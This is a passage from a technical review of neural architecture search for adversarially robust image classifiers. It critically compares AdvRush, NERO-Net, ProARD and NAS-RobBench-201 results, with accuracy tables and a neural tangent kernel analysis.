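The curvature penalty explains only part of AdvRush's advantage. A DARTS search of the same length without the penalty found a network with 84.01% clean accuracy and 52.03% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 53.07% for AdvRush. The penalty therefore seems to have added about 1 point of robust accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

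Even the gain in clean accuracy may be partly luck. Mok and colleagues repeated the search with values of γ from 0.001 to 0.1. Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 52.70% and 53.67%, but clean accuracy was 87.30% at the usual γ of 0.01, 85.68% at 0.005 and 83.15% at 0.02. A different search might easily have found a network about as accurate as P-DARTS.

The ranking also depends on how the networks are trained. With a weight decay of 0.0005, AdvRush still led under 20-step PGD, at 54.61%, but DARTS rose from sixth place to second, at 53.14%, and RobNet-free fell from second to fifth. Weight decay thus affected the order of these networks at least as much as whether their search was aimed at robustness.

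AdvRush's results on SVHN are hard to believe. It had 91.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and P-DARTS had 89.58%, while Rice and colleagues' best result with the same attack limit was 61.0%. Mok and colleagues suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on an easy dataset. Masked gradients or a fault in the test seem more likely to me, and running AutoAttack or a transfer attack could check this. AdvRush's results on CIFAR-100 are more ordinary. It reached 30.15% under 20-step PGD, compared with 28.67% for DenseNet-121, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

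### Putting attacks into the search

Mok and colleagues found that choosing the architecture by its loss on attacked images produced less robust networks than plain DARTS, which ignores robustness, even though this approach seems closer to the ideal problem than a penalty on curvature. Choosing the architecture parameters by the loss under seven-step PGD gave networks with 46% to 47% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and using FGSM gave 46% to 49%, compared with 50.45% for plain DARTS.

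Mok and colleagues suggest that the two levels of the search interfered with each other, because the weights were fitted to clean images and the architecture to attacked ones. The chosen cells also contained more pooling and plain copies and fewer separable convolutions. The networks examined had 2.1 to 3.0 million weights, compared with 4.2 million for AdvRush. An operation with no weights cannot learn a fragile pattern, so it may look good during the search, when the rest of the network has no robustness. After adversarial training, however, more convolutions are useful. Guo and colleagues avoid the mismatch between clean and attacked images by training their supernet's weights on attacked images too.

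An architecture chosen at an attack strength of 8/255 may not be the best at 4/255 or 16/255. WsrNAS, by Cheng and colleagues (2023), searches for robustness across a range of strengths. Running PGD at every strength would multiply the computation, so the method trains a small model to estimate the adversarial perturbations. This adds another approximation to the search, and the estimated perturbations may be weaker for some architectures than for others.

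### Extending a network and scoring untrained ones

A search can also start from a network that already has good clean accuracy. NADAR, by Yanxi Li and colleagues (2021), keeps such a network as a backbone and searches for extra cells to attach to it, aiming to make the combined network more robust while preserving the backbone's accuracy. This addresses the loss of accuracy more directly than searching for robustness alone. But the extra cells add weights and computation, so a fair test would compare the combined network with the same backbone made wider or deeper to match.

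The methods that need the least compute score candidate networks without training them. CRoZe, by Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), gives an untrained network clean and perturbed versions of the same images and measures how similar its features, gradients and updated weights are between the two. Scoring many candidates this way can take less compute than adversarially training one. However, the score has to predict the result of hundreds of epochs of training. Small changes in training can change how fully trained networks rank, as the weight-decay results show, so no score computed before training can rank candidates correctly for every training recipe.

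### Evolution without adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, removed adversarial training from the search because, they argue, it hides how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. They looked instead for networks that resist attacks after ordinary training.

The evolutionary search by Valentim and colleagues keeps one parent network and creates four mutated copies in each generation. A mutation can add, duplicate or remove layers, change the connections, or alter settings such as the number of filters and the optimiser. The program trains each candidate on clean images for 10 to 30 minutes and keeps the best one. Each run covers 100 generations and 400 candidates, which takes roughly 70 to 200 hours of training. They did five runs, starting from NSGA-Net, an earlier evolved network that had shown some resistance to FGSM.

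At first, only clean accuracy counts. Once the average reaches 80%, the search switches to the score

$$F = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under FGSM at 8/255. The best network found had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, for a score of 0.798. The score gives more weight to clean accuracy, since a 10-point increase in C would raise it by 0.077, compared with 0.027 for the same increase in A.

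They then trained this network and NSGA-Net for longer, ten times each. Their table of results counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The figures below are shares of all test images, obtained where necessary by multiplying by clean accuracy:

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net, 3.4 million weights | NERO-Net, 26.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
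| Ordinary | FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary | 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD training | Clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| PGD training | 20-step PGD | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| PGD training | AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The NERO-Net paper's abstract reports robustness of 47% under FGSM with ordinary training and 40% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. As shares of all test images, these figures are 44.8% and 34.0%. With ordinary training, NERO-Net has almost no accuracy under PGD, and Valentim and colleagues accept that calling it robust would be misleading. After adversarial training, it is 6 points less robust than the network the search started from, with eight times as many weights.

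They suggest that the larger network needed its own training settings. This is plausible because they used a weight decay of 0.0001, which lowered a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by almost 6 points in Pang and colleagues' tests. They also trained for 200 epochs, so robust overfitting may have harmed the larger network more if they tested the final weights. These are reasons to think that both networks could do better, but not that NERO-Net would overtake NSGA-Net.

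After adversarial training, NERO-Net kept about 60% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, while NSGA-Net kept about 52%. This test used only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, but the other two had made almost no difference under ℓ∞, so the advantage is probably real. It is odd that a search using ℓ∞ attacks produced a network that is better under ℓ2 and worse under ℓ∞, and the experiment does not show whether the cause is the search or the network's size.

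### Why single-step scores mislead

Suppose that brightening an image raises the loss for the first three colour steps, enough to change the predicted label, and then lowers it again. FGSM moves eight steps at once and lands where the prediction is correct. PGD moves two steps at a time and finds the error on the way. A network can therefore resist FGSM because its loss is strongly curved, whereas AdvRush selects architectures whose loss has low curvature.

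An ordinary network can do surprisingly well under FGSM. After ordinary training, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 50.16% accuracy under FGSM but 0.00% under ten-step PGD. FGSM accuracy after ordinary training is also a poor guide to robustness after adversarial training. Among the seven architectures that Mok and colleagues trained, RobNet-free had the lowest FGSM accuracy after ordinary training (36.99%) but the second-highest AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training. ResNet-18 had 50.71% accuracy under FGSM but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the seven. The rank correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3, though seven networks are too few to estimate it well.

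Valentim and colleagues knew that FGSM overestimates robustness, but they used it because nearly every candidate with ordinary training would score close to zero under PGD, leaving the search with no basis for choosing between them. A much smaller attack limit might have avoided this, since ordinary networks keep some accuracy under multi-step attacks at 1/255. They could also have trained each candidate adversarially for a few epochs, but this would not have isolated the effect of the architecture, as they intended.

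### Many robust networks from one training run

A search usually produces one network, which then needs full adversarial training. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains a supernet whose sub-networks are ready to use, which helps when deploying robust classifiers on devices with different computing limits. OATS and SOLAR also offer a choice of widths, but ProARD additionally varies the depth and the internal width of each block, which gives more than 10¹⁹ sub-networks.

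The method first trains the largest network with TRADES for 300 epochs, then uses it as a teacher for smaller networks that share its weights. In each update, a smaller network learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities for a clean image, both on that image and on an attacked version of it. The smaller networks vary only in width for the first 120 epochs, in width and depth for the next 120, and in all three dimensions for the last 120. The order affects accuracy; when Mousavi and colleagues sampled sub-networks of every size from the start, the most accurate one was 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50.

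To choose a network for a given device, an evolutionary search looks for good candidates within a limit on computation, using a small predictor of clean accuracy and 20-step PGD accuracy. The predictor was trained on measurements of 2,000 sub-networks, and its typical error on 300 others was about 0.7 points for both accuracies. That is accurate enough to reject poor candidates but not to rank the best ones reliably.

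The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD. RSLAD applies the same teacher-based training to one network at a time, with a WRN-34-10 as the teacher.

| Network | Training | Weights on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 23.5 million | 84.7 / 52.6% | 54.6 / 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | RSLAD | 23.5 million | 86.0 / 52.6% | 55.3 / 26.5% |
| ResNet-50 type | ProARD | 24.9 million | 87.0 / 54.2% | 60.1 / 25.9% |
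| MobileNetV3 | TRADES | 4.2 million | 80.0 / 48.6% | 53.4 / 27.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | RSLAD | 4.2 million | 81.2 / 50.5% | 54.9 / 28.7% |
| MobileNetV3 type | ProARD | 5.3 million | 80.6 / 50.9% | 55.3 / 27.8% |

ProARD's networks are about as good as separately trained ones, and the larger type is better on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's accuracy is 4.8 points higher than RSLAD's on clean images and 0.6 points lower under PGD. None of these results includes AutoAttack. ProARD's small CIFAR-10 network has 25% more weights than the standard MobileNetV3, although Mousavi and colleagues say it needs the same amount of computation.

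ProARD reportedly takes one-sixtieth of the computation needed to train separate networks for 50 devices. For this to be true, each separate run would have to take more computation than all 660 epochs of ProARD's training. This is possible if the figure includes training a large teacher for each network, but one teacher could serve all 50. The saving would then be smaller, though probably still large, because the computation needed to train ProARD does not grow with the number of devices.

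### Searched and hand-designed networks at larger sizes

Most of the searched networks are small, while the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 have hundreds of millions of weights. AdvRush reaches 87.30% clean and 50.05% robust accuracy, almost the same as WRN-34-R with PGD training (87.85% and 50.03%), with about one-sixteenth as many weights. The two teams used different training settings, which can change robust accuracy by several points. Even so, the search seems to have found a small network that uses its weights very efficiently.

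Designers can enlarge a network built from a searched cell by adding channels or more copies of the cell. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adjusts both to match the complexity of AdvRush and RACL networks in its comparisons. When Guo and colleagues enlarged RobNet-large from 6.9 to 33.4 million weights in this way, clean accuracy rose by 7.1 points but accuracy under 100-step PGD rose by only 1.0. The enlarged network was 2.3 points less robust than the much smaller RobNet-free. A cell chosen for a small network may therefore be a poor choice for a large one, and the designer must still decide how to distribute depth and width across the stages.

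## What large sets of trained architectures show about search

A search usually produces one network, so its result doesn't show how good the other candidates were or how much luck was involved. If researchers train every network in a small search space, they can look up the true rank of any network a search method picks. Guo and colleagues did this only partially. They sampled 1,000 sub-networks, which started from shared weights and were each trained individually for only three epochs.

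### Every cell in a small space

The standard search space for such studies is NAS-Bench-201, whose networks repeat a cell with four nodes. Each node takes input from all earlier nodes, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, 3 × 3 average pooling, an unchanged copy, or zero, which removes the connection. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many are equivalent. For example, if every connection out of a node is zero, the operations leading into it have no effect. Removing the duplicates leaves 6,466 networks.

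Jung and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinarily trained versions of these networks. According to *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023), they used FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all 6,466 networks adversarially and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each network with three random seeds on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 (120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels). Each run used seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 50 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0001. The 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. They tested each network with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255, but their comparisons of search methods use only FGSM and PGD.

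### How much the cell matters

Wu and colleagues report that FGSM accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 40% to 70%. This range must be for the 3/255 perturbation limit, because their most robust network reaches only 53.7% under FGSM at 8/255. That network has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

The ten most robust networks are very similar. They mostly use 3 × 3 convolutions, except on the fourth connection, where copying the input unchanged works best. In the usual numbering for NAS-Bench-201, the fourth connection runs straight from the cell's input to its output, so if the paper follows that numbering, the best cells are a kind of residual block.

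To check for gradient masking, Wu and colleagues grouped the networks by how many of the six connections were zero and tested the most robust network in each group:

| Connections removed | Clean | Square Attack, 3/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 69.29% | 69.24% | 48.26% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 68.84% | 68.74% | 47.98% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 67.86% | 67.79% | 47.11% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 64.82% | 64.72% | 44.42% |
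| 4 | 53.20% | 44.27% | 45.28% | 31.91% |

Square Attack is weaker than PGD on the first four networks, as expected. On the last network it is one point stronger, so PGD probably overstates the robustness of some very sparse networks, though there is no sign of this in the best networks.

The table is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that dense connections help, but neither comparison holds the number of weights or the amount of computation fixed. A 3 × 3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1 × 1 convolution with the same channels, while pooling and copying have none, so a cell with five 3 × 3 convolutions and a copy is one of the largest in the search space. Much of the 30-point range may therefore reflect differences in size. The depth and width experiments of Shihua Huang and colleagues are more informative about shape because they compared networks with equal computation.

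### Which rankings survive a change of test

Wu and colleagues also compared their results on CIFAR-10 with those of Jung and colleagues for the same architectures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. All attacks in this table have a limit of 8/255:

| Measure | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
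|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy after adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

A network's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its eventual robustness far better than its PGD accuracy at that stage does. An accurate network with ordinary training has about 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while a network that gives every image the same label has 10%, because no attack can change its output. Ranking ordinary networks by PGD accuracy can therefore put useless networks above good ones.

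Valentim and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their evolutionary search. Their robustness score counted only images that a network had classified correctly before the attack, so a network that assigned every image to the same class could score very well. They therefore penalised any candidate that assigned more than 90% of images to a single class.

The correlation of 0.985 matters most for the trade-off because it means that cells with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher robust accuracy too. Raising the TRADES weight β, by contrast, usually increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues searched for the highest clean accuracy, the networks they found averaged 79.6% clean accuracy and 47.8% accuracy under PGD. The most robust network has 79.4% and 48.2%, so the two goals hardly conflict in this search space.

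However, a better cell may not reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Clean accuracy after ordinary training has a rank correlation of 0.977 with clean accuracy after adversarial training, so cells that do well in one setting mostly do well in the other. A good cell could raise both accuracies by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Even with correlations this high, the rankings can also disagree widely about individual networks. Two rankings of 6,466 networks with a correlation of 0.985 typically differ by about 320 places per network (root mean square). The rankings agree better on weak networks than on strong ones. This may explain why Mok and colleagues found a much lower correlation, about 0.3, between FGSM accuracy after ordinary training and AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training. They compared only seven networks, all reasonably good,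 whereas NAS-Bench-201 includes many poor cells that do badly on every measure.

The rankings agreed well across the three datasets, which supports searching on a small dataset to save computation. However, all three datasets have tiny images, and every network was trained with the same recipe. A different recipe could change the order of the best networks, as changing the weight decay did for Mok and colleagues' networks. The weight decay used here, 0.0001, had also done badly in Pang and colleagues' tests.

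Wu and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to the test images. At the highest severity, accuracy under 14 of these had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with PGD accuracy at 8/255. For changes in contrast, the correlation was −0.57, but the networks did very badly on those images, so their ranking may mean little.

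### Search against random choice

With a complete table of results, researchers can test a search method by looking up each candidate's accuracy instead of training the network. Wu and colleagues gave three methods 150 lookups each and averaged the results of 100 runs. Random search draws 150 networks and keeps the best. Local search starts from one network, tries changing single operations, and repeatedly moves to a better network until no change helps. Regularised evolution mutates good candidates and discards the oldest.

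They also tested methods that use no lookups. KNAS, EigenNAS, NASWOT and NASI score untrained networks, while DARTS and AdvRush search by gradient descent.

| Method | Information used | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network | complete table | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |
| Local search | 150 PGD accuracies | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 150 PGD accuracies | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
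| Random search | 150 PGD accuracies | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Random search | 150 clean accuracies | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| KNAS | untrained networks | 76.7% | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | untrained networks | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | untrained networks | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASI | untrained networks | 66.6% | 56.7% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | shared weights | 58.7% | 48.9% | 33.0% |
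| DARTS | shared weights | 33.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% |

Local search beats random search by 1.0 point in accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and by 2.3 points in clean accuracy. Both searches look up the accuracy of networks that have already been trained. In practice, getting each of these accuracies would require a full adversarial training run, so a method that can only estimate accuracy would probably gain less.

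The advantage is small because the space contains many good networks. If each network is equally likely to be drawn, the best of 150 will rank about 43rd out of 6,466 on average. A network at about that rank is only about a point less robust than the best one. This may slightly overstate the true gap, because the highest of thousands of noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck.

AdvRush was the best of seven architectures in Mok and colleagues' own tests, but in this space it chose a network 14 points less robust than the one random search found. The comparison is unfair to AdvRush, since random search had 150 true accuracies to choose from. A single randomly chosen cell would be a better baseline for a method that doesn't look up accuracies. Wu and colleagues don't give the average accuracy in numbers, but the network DARTS chose has 28.6% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255, below their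 stated range of 40% to 70%, so DARTS probably did worse than a typical random choice. AdvRush's network, at 49.2%, is in the lower third of that range.

One possible cause is that gradient-based search can favour operations without weights, such as copying and pooling, because they work well before the convolutions have learned anything. AdvRush's original search space may have prevented this, in which case some of AdvRush's earlier success came from the search space rather than the curvature penalty.

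### Predicting robustness with the neural tangent kernel

Wu and colleagues also tried to explain which architectures generalise well, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK measures how much a small training step on one image would change the network's output for another:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \big\langle \nabla_w f(x_i),\; \nabla_w f(x_j)\big\rangle$$

The gradients are with respect to the weights w, at their random starting values in an infinitely wide network. If K is the matrix of these values for N training images and y is the list of their labels, +1 or −1, then earlier theory for ordinary training bounds the test error by roughly

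$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}}$$

where L is the number of layers. Suppose there are two images, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the other. If they have the same label, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.25. If they have different labels, it is 5. The bound is therefore worse when a network treats images of different classes as similar.

Wu and colleagues extended this to training that gives weight 1 − β to the clean loss and β to the adversarial loss. Each update then combines a gradient from the clean image with one from the attacked image. Taking the inner product of two such combinations gives

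$$K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K + \bar K^\top\big) + \beta^2 \hat K$$

Here K̂ is the kernel between attacked images, and K̄ is the kernel between clean and attacked images. The bound on clean error uses K_all in place of K. The bound on robust error uses the same formula, but with each clean image replaced by its attacked version and each attacked image by one attacked twice. With purely adversarial training (β = 1), clean error therefore depends on the kernel for attacked images, and robust error on the kernel for twice-attacked images.

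The theorem applies to very wide networks that sort inputs into two classes, and the search can vary their activation functions, shortcuts and filter sizes. The weights in such networks hardly change during training, and Wu and colleagues accept that this cannot fully explain how practical networks succeed.

The score they tested on the benchmark also differs from the bound in the theorem. They first simplified the bound by replacing yᵀK⁻¹y with its upper limit, N/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. A larger λ gives a better bound, but N cancels, so the simplified bound no longer improves with more data.

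They then estimated λ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues. In the two-image example, raising the similarity from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the Frobenius norm from 1.65 to 1.90 but reduces the smallest eigenvalue from 0.4 to 0.1. The score can therefore rise when the bound gets worse, so a correlation between the score and accuracy is not good evidence for the theorem.

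The measured correlations follow the pattern the theory suggests. After adversarial training, scores computed on attacked images predicted accuracy better than scores computed on clean ones. Scores using FGSM images were generally better predictors than those using PGD images, which also take more computation.

The kernel worked well for search but was not clearly necessary. KNAS, which used the kernel of PGD-attacked images, chose a network with 47.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, matching the best of 150 fully trained random networks. NASWOT, which does not use the kernel, chose a network only 0.1 points less robust. EigenNAS and NASWOT have identical results on all five published measures, so they probably picked the same cell.

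### Searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's topology can make it robust without adversarial training. Under weak attacks, networks found by architecture search were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks. Hand-designed networks were more robust on larger datasets or harder tasks. Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that robustness depends significantly on topology.

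This is a useful warning against generalising from CIFAR-10, but it is little help in choosing which networks to train adversarially. Valentim and colleagues point out that none of the compared networks had been designed to resist attacks, and that the tests covered only ℓ∞ perturbations. A stronger objection is that, on NAS-Bench-201, PGD accuracy after ordinary training is a poor guide to robustness after adversarial training. A searched network that is less robust than a hand-designed one in this comparison might therefore still be more robust once both are adversarially trained.

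### From small cells to large networks

The networks in NAS-RobBench-201 are much less accurate than the leading robust networks, so a cell that ranks first there may not be the best choice at a larger size. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* reports 52.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for an AdvRush network enlarged to 67.5 million weights, compared with 55.49% for RobustResNet-A2, which has 39 million.

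The figure for RobustResNet-A2 is identical to the one Shihua Huang and colleagues report, so the networks probably had similar training. If so, their WRN-34-12, with 66.5 million weights and 51.97% robust accuracy, is a good comparison for the enlarged AdvRush network. The searched cell would then be 0.7 points better than a standard network of the same size, and 2.8 points worse than a smaller network with better proportions.

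In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) fixed the network's layout, meaning where each type of cell goes and how the number of filters changes through the network. They then searched for cells that lower both the clean and the adversarial loss. They report that the architecture they found transfers well to more complex tasks, although searched networks are usually thought to transfer poorly. Part of that success may come from the fixed layout, and comparing the searched cells with random cells in the same layout would show how much.

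Generated data could further reduce the benefit of a better cell, since Peng and colleagues' redesign helped least on a large network trained with such data. NAS-RobBench-201 used no generated images and only 50 epochs of training, which may favour cells that learn quickly from limited data. A direct test would take several cells from different parts of its ranking, scale them up to networks that use equal computation, and train them all on the same generated images. If the order changed, searching with small networks and little data would be a poor way to choose a large network.
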